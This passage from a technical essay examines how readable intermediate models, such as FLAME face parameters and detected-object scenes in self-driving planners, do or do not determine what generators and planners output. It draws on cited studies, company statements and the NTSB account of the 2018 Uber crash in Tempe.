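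This method covers attributes that FLAME has no parameters for, such as age and skin colour, but the controls are less reliable. A learned direction for one attribute can change others, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this gets worse when they edit several at once. If the direction for race also changes the hairstyle, a difference in accuracy could come from the hair. They removed the hair in one check and found similar trends. For pose and expression, an auditor would do better to set them with a face model and have human raters confirm that the person still looks the same.

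### Why generators dropped the face model and some returned to it

FLAME cannot represent everything a face does. Its standard mesh lacks the inside of the mouth, so Navard and Lim added 200 points for it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the mesh may be too coarse for fine expressions. Ye, Deng and Edalat (2026) write in *MoCoTalk* that face models often miss small movements of the lips and jaw, and that fitting errors add to the problem. A generator that follows such a model closely will repeat its omissions.

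In 2024, two prominent systems did not use a 3D face model. EMO, from Alibaba, generated video directly from a portrait and a sound recording. VASA-1, from Microsoft, represented facial movement with codes that a network had learned. These systems could reproduce any movement they learned from their training videos, even if no one had defined a parameter for it. VASA-1 still accepted a few controls, such as the direction of gaze, but its movement codes had no meanings fixed in advance.

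By 2026, several research groups were using FLAME to control video generators again. They compared their systems with HunyuanPortrait, a 2025 system that controls the generator with learned codes extracted from the driving video. Besides Loki, they include two with different ways of passing on the geometry:

- *FG-Portrait* builds one FLAME head for the portrait and another for the desired pose and expression. It calculates how each point on the face moves between them and gives these movements to the generator.
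- Ni, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CatPortrait*, draw the moving FLAME head as a plain untextured video and place it beside an empty frame. A pretrained video generator fills in the empty half with the person from the portrait.

The table gives each group's own results for transferring movement between different people. The groups used different tests, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

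| Measure | With FLAME | HunyuanPortrait |
|---|---|---|
| Loki, head angle error | 2.24° | 2.19° |
| Loki, expression error | 0.083 | 0.085 |
| Loki, identity similarity | 0.791 | 0.823 |
| CatPortrait, error in facial points | 6.99 | 6.96 |
| CatPortrait, identity similarity | 0.803 | 0.829 |
| FG-Portrait, head pose error | 7.76 | 9.22 |
| FG-Portrait, expression error | 0.652 | 0.658 |
| FG-Portrait, identity similarity | 0.462 | 0.455 |

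Only the difference in FG-Portrait's head pose error is large. The comparison may also slightly favor CatPortrait, because its developers trained it on part of the two video collections they used for testing, while they used HunyuanPortrait already trained. On this evidence, a readable face model can transfer movement as well as learned codes can, but not clearly better.

Results for expression are modest for both approaches. Navard and Lim put the best achievable score on their measure at about 0.03 and the score of a system with no skill at about 0.10. Loki and HunyuanPortrait each improve on the no-skill score by less than a quarter of that difference. The measure also depends on FLAME, because the testers fit FLAME to the output before comparing expressions. If a generator leaves out a lip twitch that FLAME cannot represent, the omission does not count as an error, so the test cannot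 settle the complaint that led developers to abandon face models.

Lip movement in speech is a less circular test. MoCoTalk combines a FLAME mesh with sound, facial points and a portrait, and uses an additional program to track the mouth. It scored only 1.19 for how well the lips matched the sound, compared with 4.44 for Hallo2, which is driven by sound. The face model may not be the main cause of the gap, because SadTalker also uses numbers from a face model and scored 3.97. Ye, Deng and Edalat attribute the gap to rivals being trained for a single objective.

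Picture quality varies just as much, but using FLAME does not in itself make it poor. When Loki reproduced a video of the same person, its images differed far more from the original than HunyuanPortrait's did, and Navard and Lim leave this gap as an open problem. CatPortrait, which kept the design of its pretrained video generator unchanged, scored higher than HunyuanPortrait for image quality (37.6 to 36.5) when transferring movement between people.

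The clearer practical advantage is that developers need less video to train the controls. Loki used under two hours, while HunyuanPortrait used more than 2,500. Neither figure includes the data used to pretrain the generators, and Loki also depends on several ready-made networks to fit FLAME to its videos.

### How much the readable numbers still determine

An experiment with CatPortrait comes close to changing a single group of numbers on its own. Normally, the program replaces the driving person's head shape with the portrait subject's before it draws the FLAME head. Ni and colleagues skipped this replacement and left the movements unchanged. The identity score fell from 0.803 to 0.743, and the error in facial points rose from 6.99 to 7.93. The generator evidently uses the head shape, even though it also has the portrait.

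Navard and Lim tested whether Loki relies on the map by training new versions with parts of it missing. Without the values that describe how expression moves the face, the expression error rose from 0.083 to 0.144, worse than a system with no skill. This shows that the generator had no other good source for the expression, though retrained versions give only indirect evidence about the original.

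In all these systems, the face model's numbers do not specify hair, teeth, skin texture or background, which the generator takes from the portrait or invents. The portrait is therefore a side channel. That is legitimate for appearance, but an auditor would want to know whether the portrait also influences the expression. To test this, the auditor could keep the FLAME numbers fixed, use a smiling and a neutral portrait of the same person, and check whether the expressions in the two outputs differ.

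Some systems let a network change the movement as well. Yao, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *FFAvatar*, build a head from many small coloured blobs attached to the FLAME mesh. When FLAME moves the mesh, the blobs move with it. A second network then adds corrections for movements that FLAME misses:

final head = head moved by FLAME + correction(pose, expression, camera)

As in the pendulum model, the result is the sum of a readable formula and a network's output. However, this network's only inputs are a fixed template, FLAME's pose and expression numbers, and the camera position, with no recording of the desired movement. Once the photographs have fixed the person's appearance, the readable numbers and the camera position therefore still determine everything the head does.

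FLAME's formula alone no longer determines how each number affects the face. Suppose the formula moves the corner of the mouth by 5 mm for a certain value of ψ. The correction might add 3 mm or take 3 mm away, so an auditor who reads ψ and applies the formula gets the wrong movement. Because the correction also depends on the camera, the same expression could look different when the viewer moves to the side. FFAvatar moves the average FLAME head and stores the individual's head shape as learned offsets, so an operator has no identity numbers to read.

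Yao and colleagues say the correction captures each person's own way of moving, but its formula has no separate input for the person. The network could therefore capture these differences only if information about the person leaked into the pose and expression numbers, or if the network were trained separately for each person.

The correction seems to matter little on average. In tests with eight photographs of each person, it lowered the expression error from 0.084 to 0.079 and the pose error from 0.117 to 0.114. It also slowed the system from 468 frames per second to 31. An operator who values predictable controls could reasonably leave it out. The correction could still be large for unusual expressions, so an auditor should compare the blobs' positions with and without it for each expression that matters. Developers could also penalise the correction's size during training, as they do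 in physics hybrids.

### Whose faces the model can represent

A morphable model learns what faces look like from scans of people. *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation* (Feng, Bolkart and colleagues, 2022) reports that the most widely used model of facial colour was built from scans of 200 white people. When a program fits such a model to a photograph of someone with dark skin, it tends to estimate the skin as too light and the lighting as too dim.

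The photograph alone cannot rule this out, because the brightness of a pixel is roughly the skin's reflectance multiplied by the light falling on it. A brightness of 0.3 can mean a reflectance of 0.3 in light of strength 1, or a reflectance of 0.6 in light of strength 0.5. The choice between them then depends on which face is more likely under the model.

To measure the effect, Feng and colleagues placed scans of 206 people in 50 lighting environments and tested how well programs recovered the skin tone. They used a scale in degrees:

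skin tone = arctan((L − 50)/b) × 180/π

where L is lightness and b is yellowness. With b at 20, light skin with an L of 70 comes out at 45 degrees and dark skin with an L of 30 at −45 degrees. The table shows the average error for the lightest and darkest of six skin types, and for all six. DECA is a widely used program that fits FLAME to photographs, and TRUST is the program that Feng and colleagues developed.

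| Program | Lightest skin | Darkest skin | All types |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECA | 9.3° | 84.1° | 28.7° |
| TRUST with the older colour model | 12.4° | 46.4° | 16.2° |
| TRUST with a balanced colour model | 11.9° | 18.2° | 13.9° |

DECA's error for the darkest skin is almost as large as the difference between the light and dark skin in the example. TRUST removes about half of that error by estimating the lighting from the whole scene instead of the face alone. Most of the remaining improvement came from a new colour model, built from only 54 scans that covered the full range of skin types. The old colour model, which is the readable component, was therefore a large part of the problem, and its makers could correct it by choosing different people to scan. An auditor who checked only the average over all skin types would have missed DECA's large error on the darkest skin.

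Loki, CatPortrait and FG-Portrait avoid this error because they use FLAME only for geometry and take skin colour from the portrait. MoCoTalk may not avoid it entirely, because it uses DECA's estimate of the lighting to shade the mesh it gives to the generator. If DECA mistakes dark skin for dim light, the shading will be too dark. Its developers could check this by comparing DECA's lighting estimates for people with different skin types photographed under the same lamp.

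The limitation also applies to audits. The generator that Kortylewski and colleagues described in 2018 draws its identities from a later face model, also built from 200 scans. Testers can use the generator to check how a recognition network responds to a turned head. It is much less suitable for identifying which groups of people the network fails to recognise, because it can produce only faces that resemble the 200 scans.

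## Driving planners that display the scene they detect

The face generators take their readable numbers from a separate fitting program, but some research planners for self-driving cars learn to produce a readable scene themselves. They detect road users and lanes in camera images, forecast how the road users will move, and plan the car's path for the next few seconds. Engineers train all these stages together. Well-known examples are UniAD (2023), VAD (2023) and SparseDrive (2024).

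An engineer can display the detected scene beside the planned path. If the display shows a pedestrian and the plan has the car slowing down, the pedestrian seems to explain the braking, but whether it does depends on how the scene reaches the planner.

### Boxes on the display, vectors in the planner

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SparseDrive*, represent every road user in two forms. One is a box, given by 11 numbers for position, size, direction and velocity. The other is a learned vector, a list of numbers without assigned meanings. Lane dividers and road edges similarly have a readable line of points and a learned vector. The system then works as follows:

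1. An image network turns the camera pictures into maps of visual features.
2. A detection stage uses these maps to adjust the boxes and lines and to update the vectors.
3. The planner creates a vector for the car itself, which exchanges information with the vectors of road users and lanes and with stored vectors from earlier moments.
4. From the results, the planner forecasts the movements of the other road users and proposes several paths for the car, each with a score.
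5. A fixed rule sets the score of a path to zero if it would collide with a forecast movement. The car takes the path with the highest remaining score.

Step 3 uses the boxes only to encode where each vector belongs. Most of the original information about a road user is in its vector, so an engineer who overwrote a box by hand would leave much of it unchanged.

The planner also receives camera information that bypasses the detected objects. The vector that represents the car itself starts as an average of features from the front camera. Sun and colleagues chose this partly so that the planner could react to obstacles that the detection stage misses. This is sensible for safety, but it means the car can brake for something that never appears on the display.

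VAD plans its path without using some of its readable output. Each object's vector is turned into a label such as "pedestrian" in one branch and used to compute the forecasts and the path in another, so changing the label would not change the path. UniAD also passes learned vectors between its stages.

End-to-end training has not emptied the boxes of meaning, because the training loss still includes their errors, as in a joint bottleneck:

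loss = detection + map + forecast + path + depth

No term in the loss makes the planned path depend on the detected boxes. The boxes are also incomplete. In a standard tracking test, the smaller version of SparseDrive tracked 49.9% of the labelled objects, the larger version 60.1% and UniAD 46.7%. Many of the missed objects may have been distant or partly hidden, but an auditor cannot assume that a stretch of road is empty because the display shows nothing there.

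### What object labels do for the path

An older design helps to explain why engineers train planners to detect objects even if the path does not pass through the boxes. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, built a network that takes laser scans and a detailed map and then splits into two branches. One outputs boxes and forecasts for other vehicles. The other gives every location around the car a cost at each future moment t. The planner samples many drivable paths and chooses the one with the lowest total:

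cost of path s = c¹(s¹) + c²(s²) + … + cᵀ(sᵀ)

The boxes do not appear in this sum, but their labels help in training. A recorded human path crosses only a small part of the area, so it provides little feedback about the rest. Labelled vehicles provide much more feedback, and both branches share the layers that learn from it. Zeng and colleagues say this makes learning much faster, and their planner produced safer paths than the alternatives they tested. Object labels can therefore improve the planned path even though it does not depend on the displayed objects.

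Engineers can also use the detected objects after planning, to check the planned path. Sun and colleagues compared moving the finished path away from detected objects, as UniAD does, with rejecting candidate paths by SparseDrive's rule. The table shows the planned paths' average distance from the path a human driver took and the share of planned paths that would have hit something.

| Planner | Use of detected objects after planning | Distance from human path | Collision rate |
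|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | None | 0.61 m | 0.25% |
| UniAD | Path moved away from them | 0.73 m | 0.61% |
| SparseDrive | None | 0.61 m | 0.12% |
| SparseDrive | Path moved away from them | 0.76 m | 0.30% |
| SparseDrive | Colliding candidates rejected | 0.61 m | 0.08% |

Moving the path increased both the collision rate and the distance from the human path in both planners. The collision rate more than doubled, which is the more serious result because even a harmless swerve increases the distance. Sun and colleagues attribute the worse results to the break with end-to-end training. Another likely reason is that a correction based on a misplaced box can push a good path towards a real obstacle. Rejecting candidates is less risky because the car still follows a path that the planner proposed.

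### What the car's own motion explains

These results are open-loop, meaning that a program compares the planned path with a recording and nobody drives it. In 2024, Zhiqi Li and colleagues argued that such tests on nuScenes, the street recordings behind the scores above, mostly reward knowledge of the car's own motion. According to *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the usual scores hardly changed when Li's group removed the camera input.

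If a car is travelling straight ahead and its driver accelerates gently, at 0.2 m/s², a planner that detected no objects and kept the current speed would be wrong by 0.1 m after one second, 0.4 m after two and 0.9 m after three. Its average error would be about 0.47 m, lower than SparseDrive's 0.61 m over all its test scenes. About three quarters of the scenes in nuScenes consist of driving straight ahead. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a planner uses the objects it displays.

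Yin, Kan and Watzenig (2025), in *MAP*, tested this more directly on UniV2X, a planner for cars that exchange data with roadside equipment. They disabled the output of one module at a time. The table gives averages over three time points between 2.5 and 4.5 seconds ahead.

| Disabled output | Distance from human path | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.46 m | 0.34% | 0.74% |
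| Tracked road users | 3.43 m | 0.74% | 0.89% |
| Road map | 3.46 m | 0.44% | 0.74% |
| Forecasts | 3.43 m | 0.74% | 0.94% |

The average distance barely changed, and it fell slightly without the road users or the forecasts. The researchers call the losses marginal and suspect that the planner fails to use what its modules supply. However, removing either the road users or the forecasts more than doubled the collision rate. Other road users may matter only in the few scenes where the car would otherwise hit one, and these scenes have little effect on an average distance. But the higher collision rate may reflect only a few extra collisions. All the rates at single time points are multiples of about 0.148%, which suggests around 675 test cases and an increase from two or three collisions to five.

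Their own planner shows a similar pattern. It has no tracking or forecasting modules and relies on features from the road map, the camera view and the car's current motion. Its distance from the human path was only 2.48 m, but its collision rate was 0.94%. It also lacks a final correction step that UniV2X uses, which may account for part of the difference.

### Removing one object at a time

Disabling a whole module cannot show which object a planner reacted to in a particular scene. The audit that Guo and colleagues call CADET works on single objects. For each detected object i, a program removes the object, reruns the planner and measures how far the path moves. It then divides the result by the largest movement that any object in the scene caused:

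rᵢ = ‖path − path without object i‖

influence Iᵢ = rᵢ / max rⱼ

The program also estimates whether the object could physically matter to the car:

relevance ρᵢ = cᵢ × max(πᵢ, τᵢ) × ωᵢ

Here c is the detector's confidence that the object exists, and π measures how far the object, or its movement over the next moments, overlaps the strip of road the car could drive along. The urgency τ is 1 minus the time to collision divided by a fixed maximum, limited to values between 0 and 1. The weight ω is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. An object is suspicious if it has a large influence but little relevance:

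score = Iᵢ × (1 − ρᵢ)

The full formula also includes a factor for influence that varies with weather, road or time of day, but this factor has no effect when the program audits a single moment. The program assigns a score of zero to any object with a ρ of at least 0.6 and flags objects that score above 0.5.

If the detector is 90% confident of a car directly ahead and the class weight is 1, the car's ρ is 0.9, and the program never flags it, however strongly the planner reacts. A mailbox well away from the road has a ρ of 0. If its influence is 0.8, it scores 0.8 and the program flags it. A tree with the same ρ and an influence of 0.01 scores 0.01 because the planner barely reacts to it.

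#### A test with planted shortcuts

Real recordings don't have labels showing which of a planner's reactions are mistaken, so Guo and colleagues generated 400 artificial scenes and wrote a mock planner for them. It braked for real hazards, but also for every mailbox and, in sunny scenes, for billboards. The audit found 89% of the cases in which this planner relied on an irrelevant object, and 95% of its flags were correct, for an F1 score of 0.92. Flagging every object with a large influence on the planner scored only 0.50, because real hazards also had a large influence.

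This test suits the method well because the mock planner's hazards were vehicles and pedestrians in or near the car's path, which is also how the audit defines relevance. When the researchers weakened the planner's reliance on the shortcuts, the F1 score fell to 0.61 but was still the highest among the methods compared.

#### Results on SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues then audited the public version of SparseDrive on 81 moments from nuScenes, with 4,016 detected objects. Removing a relevant object changed the path by an average of 0.046 on a relative scale, compared with 0.005 for an irrelevant one. The ratio is about 9.5, which they take as a sign that the planner responds mostly to relevant objects.

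However, one breakdown of the results lists only 64 relevant objects and more than 3,000 irrelevant ones. When the researchers removed all the irrelevant objects in a scene at once, the path changed by 0.113 on average, though some of that change may come from the scene being unusually empty. The most influential irrelevant object in each scene moved the path by 0.048, about as much as a typical relevant object. This compares the largest of many values with an average, so it partly reflects how many irrelevant objects there are. Engineers can still use the result to find specific scenes to investigate.

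Permanently removing the flagged objects, an average of 1.63 per scene, raised the distance from the human path from 0.89 to 0.96 m and the collision rate from 0 to 0.08%. (The starting distance is higher than in the earlier table partly because the audit switched off the planner's memory.) Guo and colleagues conclude that distance is the wrong measure for this kind of reliance. The figures would also fit if some flagged objects were useful. Vehicles parked along a kerb can show where the road bends even if the car will never hit them, but CADET treats any strong reaction to them as a fault.

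#### What the audit cannot reach

The physical test uses the planner's own detections. If the detector misses a cyclist, the audit has no box to score or object to remove, so it cannot show that the planner ignored the cyclist. Guo and colleagues appear to have audited the smaller version of SparseDrive, which followed about half of the labelled objects in the tracking test.

The program can also wrongly flag a real object when the detector is unsure of it. Suppose a car is standing in the lane and the detector is only 30% confident that it exists. With a class weight of 1, its ρ cannot exceed 0.3. If the planner rightly reacts to this car more than to anything else, the score is 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 and the program flags it. Guo and colleagues propose that a self-driving car could automatically remove flagged objects while driving, which in this case would remove a real obstacle. Leaving c out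 of the formula for objects in the self-driving car's path would avoid the problem, but it would also protect some false detections.

The program removes an object by setting its learned vector to zero. This shows that the planner relies on the vector attached to a box, but not that it uses the box's position and speed. To check that, testers would have to overwrite those numbers and see whether the path changes accordingly.

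### Retraining against shortcuts

Instead of auditing a finished planner, developers can train it differently. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that traffic situations tend to occur together. If other cars in the training recordings brake mostly at junctions, a planner may learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one, and to react late to a car that brakes elsewhere.

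They first ran a trained VAD over all the training scenes and collected its vectors for objects, map elements and moving road users. A clustering program reduced these to 19 typical vectors, which stand for common contexts. They then trained a new version of VAD from scratch. Before it uses a vector for forecasting or planning, the network estimates which part of that vector it could have predicted from the typical contexts, and subtracts some of it:

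cleaned vector = original vector − gate × predictable part

The gate is a learned set of values between 0 and 1. A similar step adjusts the labels of objects and map elements. Tang and colleagues call the method an approximation, with no proof that it isolates true causes.

The new planner's average distance from the human path fell from 0.74 to 0.54 m, and its collision rate fell from 0.44% to 0.11%. The distance fell most on turns, which are rare in the data, from 1.07 to 0.69 m. In a closed-loop simulator, where the car's driving affects what it encounters next, the share of successful runs rose from 14.2% to 19.4%. The simulator result is better evidence than the open-loop scores, though another planner, DriveMoE, reached 48.6% in the same simulator.

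It is less clear that the method corrected the planner's reliance on the car's own motion. When the researchers told both planners that the car's speed was zero, the original's error rose to 6.94 m and the new one's to 4.80 m, each about nine times its normal error. According to the supplement, however, the original planner received no data about the car's own motion, which is hard to reconcile with this test. A planner should also rely on the car's speed to some extent, so the test cannot distinguish a harmful shortcut from appropriate use of speed.

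Another test added noise to the vectors of other road users. At the highest noise level, the original planner's error rose by 0.24 m and the new one's by 0.09 m. Tang and colleagues interpret this as robustness. An overseer has reason to be more cautious, because a planner that paid less attention to other road users would also be less sensitive to noise in their vectors. The typical contexts also have no names, so nobody can tell from the display what the network has subtracted.

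### Concepts read from hidden activations

Two studies from 2026 looked for meaning in the learned vectors themselves. Both used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned patterns:

vector ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern, and each z is that pattern's strength in the current scene. Most strengths are zero, which makes the patterns easier to study one by one. Researchers look at the scenes where a pattern is strongest and try to name what those scenes have in common.

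*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applied this to GTRS, a planner that rates candidate paths separately for collisions, lane keeping, traffic lights and other criteria. Several of the 256 patterns responded to a car ahead. One of them also affected the traffic-light rating, presumably because cars often queue at lights. CADET looks for shortcuts like this, but it would not flag this one because a car directly ahead is physically relevant to the path. The physical test doesn't check whether the planner reacts to an object for the right reason.

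They also switched off three patterns that seemed to harm several ratings. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The original planner, without the autoencoder, scored 0.524. The car stayed on the road more reliably but made less progress, and its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The gain is encouraging, but changing only the size of the same type of autoencoder moved the overall score between 0.418 and 0.552. The researchers chose the patterns for their effects on the ratings, so they did not need to know what the patterns meant.

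*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses one front camera and no labelled objects. Its average distance from the human path over five seconds was 1.40 m, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 m for three similar planners, so a planner can do well in open-loop tests without an explicit scene. The researchers could tell from groups of patterns, with 98.3% accuracy, whether the route went left, right or straight on. The planner receives the route as an input, which makes this result less impressive. When the researchers varied the inputs separately, the route and the car's past motion accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the patterns without any contribution from the image.

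To find patterns that respond to the scene, the researchers used an image editor to turn green lights red and to add stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which patterns changed. They then strengthened the same patterns by hand and measured the braking. A pattern that represents a reason to stop should become stronger after the edit and make the car brake when strengthened. The direction of a pattern's response to the edit matched the direction of its effect on braking in 61% of cases, where chance would give about 50%. The correlation between the two was 0.172, so the response to the edit explained only about 3% of the variation in the effect on braking. An operator could not reliably steer a car with patterns like these.

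Explicit objects, unlike these patterns, have definitions that an auditor can test them against. A pattern named "car ahead" may respond to distance, colour or vehicle type, as several of the patterns in GTRS did. CADET could not audit Gagvani and colleagues' planner, because that planner has no boxes from which to calculate relevance.

The patterns found by a sparse autoencoder can cover information that never appears in a detection box. In SparseDrive, for example, features from the front camera initialize the vector that represents the car itself. An auditor could train a sparse autoencoder on that vector and look for patterns that change the planned path while every detected object stays the same. Recordings of obstacles that the detector missed would be the natural place to start.

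## Explicit scene models in cars on the road

Outside researchers could audit SparseDrive because its developers released it. Companies that run driverless cars on public roads keep their software private, so most evidence about those cars comes from the companies' own descriptions and from crash investigations.

### Waymo's written-out scene

Waymo described its design in December 2025, in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. Three networks do most of the work:

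1. A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It outputs objects, their attributes and learned vectors.
2. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane itself may be clear, but this network can prompt the car to take another route.
3. A world decoder takes in the output of the other two. It predicts what other road users will do, maps the road and proposes paths for the car.

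Learned vectors connect the networks in Waymo's driving software, and the networks can be trained end to end. The software also outputs a compact model of the scene, with objects, their attributes and the road layout. Waymo uses this model to check paths while the car drives, run simulations and score the driving.

The decoder receives the learned vectors as well as the written-out scene, so information can bypass the scene, much as in SparseDrive. Waymo's description includes no measurement of how much the proposed paths depend on the listed objects.

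Grounding is easier to test. Engineers who know what was on a stretch of road can check whether the encoder listed all of it, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out. They would have to test the networks in the car, which Waymo trains to imitate much larger ones.

In research planners, overwriting a detected box leaves most of the information about the object untouched. Waymo's simulator offers a way around this problem because it can generate artificial camera and lidar data from a written-out scene. An engineer could add a pedestrian to the scene, generate new sensor data and run the whole driving system on it. The pedestrian would then affect the learned vectors as well as the list of objects. If the car brakes only when the pedestrian is there, the pedestrian caused the braking, at least in the simulator.

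Scoring depends more heavily on an accurate scene model. A program that scores a path by its distance from the listed pedestrians will give a perfect score to a path that hits a pedestrian missing from the list, and training on those scores would encourage such paths. Waymo derives the networks that drive, simulate and score from the same large model, so they could all miss the same things.

Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This figure covers the whole system, including the sensors and the choice of where to operate, so it does not show how much the readable scene contributes.

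### A second system that checks every path

Waymo's cars also have a separate validation layer, an example of the checker arrangement. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, Waymo says the layer tests every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

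The validation layer is partly learned. Waymo says it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so an auditor could not read all of it as a list of rules. It is also unclear how independent the layer is from the system it checks. According to the 2025 description, the world decoder produces "signals for trajectory validation" along with the paths. If the validation layer relies on those signals, a cyclist missed by the encoder could be absent from both the plan and the check.

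Waymo doesn't report in either description how often the layer rejects a path. A rejection rate alone would not be enough to judge the layer, because a low rate could mean that the planner rarely makes mistakes or that the layer rarely detects them. Waymo would also have to publish how many rejected paths were actually dangerous and how many dangerous paths got through. Sun and colleagues published a simpler test for SparseDrive, comparing collision rates with and without its rejection rule. Waymo could do the same in simulation.

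Waymo has a commercial reason to present an explicit scene model as essential. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). The article reports no test results to support this. It also notes that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt favour a company with years of testing and driving data.

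### Why Tesla and Wayve prefer fewer fixed parts

In 2025, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company used to build its driving software from explicit modules because this was "so much easier to debug", but that "codifying human values was really difficult". If a van is blocking the lane, for example, a car can wait behind it or cross the centre line to pass. A hand-written planner needs numbers for how much delay justifies how much risk, and different numbers for a wet road, a blind bend or an impatient driver behind. A network trained on human driving can learn these trade-offs from examples. Tesla had switched to an end-to-end system a couple of years before Elluswamy spoke.

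Wayve, a British start-up, trains a single large model for the entire driving task. It argues that such a model adapts more easily to new cities and conditions. Tesla and Wayve also cite the history of AI, in which simple designs with more data and computing power have often outperformed carefully engineered ones.

Waymo accepts much of this argument. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can "enumerate a set of variables that are sufficient to be a good driver". A vehicle's type, speed and turn signal are easy to list, but a pedestrian's posture may also matter, and a designer has to choose what to leave out. Waymo abandoned a large collection of specialised modules because it became impossible to maintain. But Dolgov also says that a single network, though a good start, is "wildly inadequate" for safe driving at scale, partly because engineers cannot test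 its parts separately.

His point about variables is a good reason to have a side channel, but not a reason to avoid writing out the variables that people can name. A single network can write those out too. EMMA, a research prototype Waymo built on Gemini, produced paths, detected objects and road layout directly from camera data. Understanding AI's comparison does not identify any such output that Tesla uses for inspection.

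One readable output from Wayve is the text produced by its LingoQA project, which answers questions about driving scenes in ordinary language. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) class this as post-hoc explanation, meaning the answer describes a decision but did not help produce it. Wayve's diagrams also include a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI found no details of how it works. Wayve has written about enriching the learned representations of an emergency reflex, but these representations have no fixed meanings for an inspector to check.

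Wayve and Tesla both gain from making their approaches look very different from Waymo's. Investors gave Wayve $1 billion after it presented its approach as a break with older robotics, and optimism about self-driving has raised Tesla's share price. Understanding AI suspects that the real differences are smaller than any of the three companies admits.

### Concepts that choose between paths

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (*Nature*, September 2026), Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional tried to build the explanation into the decision. Their module, CW-Net, sits inside an existing learned planner that first condenses the sensor data into a learned summary. CW-Net turns this summary into scores for concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", and the layer that ranks the candidate paths receives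 only these scores. The researchers trained the module on 130 million labelled scenes and made it imitate the original planner's choices.

The concepts therefore form a bottleneck and determine which path the planner selects. Tomov's (2026) further claim, in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, that the vehicle's final decision-making system acts only on these concepts is too strong for the road tests. In one of three cases in the 2024 version of the paper, the concepts appeared on a display that ran in parallel with the planner and did not determine the path. The test car also had a rule-based backup that could brake regardless of the path the planner selected.

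On a private track, the backup repeatedly stopped the car for a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that the planner had reacted to the cyclist, but CW-Net's display indicated otherwise. Later analysis confirmed that the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. The concepts had correctly explained the planner's behavior but not the braking, and the driver became more cautious around the cyclist as a result.

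In another test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. This false reading was still useful because the engineers could see from it what the planner was reacting to.

Errors like this were common. The 2024 version reports a precision of 23% and a recall of 77% for the concepts. If a concept applied on 100 occasions, the module would report it on 77 of them, and also on about 258 occasions when it did not apply. Precision tends to be lower for rare concepts because there are many more chances for a false alarm. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the claim by MIT News, in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, that the training data enabled CW-Net to identify concepts accurately.

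The driving score stayed within 1% of the original planner's, which is surprising given how often the concepts are wrong. Leakage could explain it. As a first check, the researchers could round every concept score to yes or no and measure how much worse the planner drives.

The study also tested whether explanations help people, which few of the studies of explicit models do. In a larger online experiment with recorded scenes from Las Vegas, people who saw CW-Net's explanations were significantly better at predicting what the car would do. The planner was an older experimental version with known gaps, so the results are only weak evidence about Motional's current cars. Motional's chief executive is one of the paper's authors.

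### Second by second in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could reconstruct much of what the software had done because the car had an older, modular design. The software gave each detected object a label, and the label determined how the next stage predicted the object's path.

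A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally received the goal of travelling along that lane. An object with the label "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The software also used an object's earlier positions, but it discarded them whenever the label changed. The NTSB's timeline includes these entries:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
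| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the last two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking steadily across the road. Two or three of her positions would have been enough to show she was moving sideways, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it gave her a new label. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

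The car still had time to stop when it was 3.9 seconds and 74 m from impact, travelling at about 20 m/s. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of about 29 m by the formula v²/(2a). Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, which raises the distance to about 42 m. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when only about 22 m remained.

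To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had also programmed the car to suppress emergency braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The car gave the operator no alert during that second, and she had been looking down at her phone until about a second before the impact. The software sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman.

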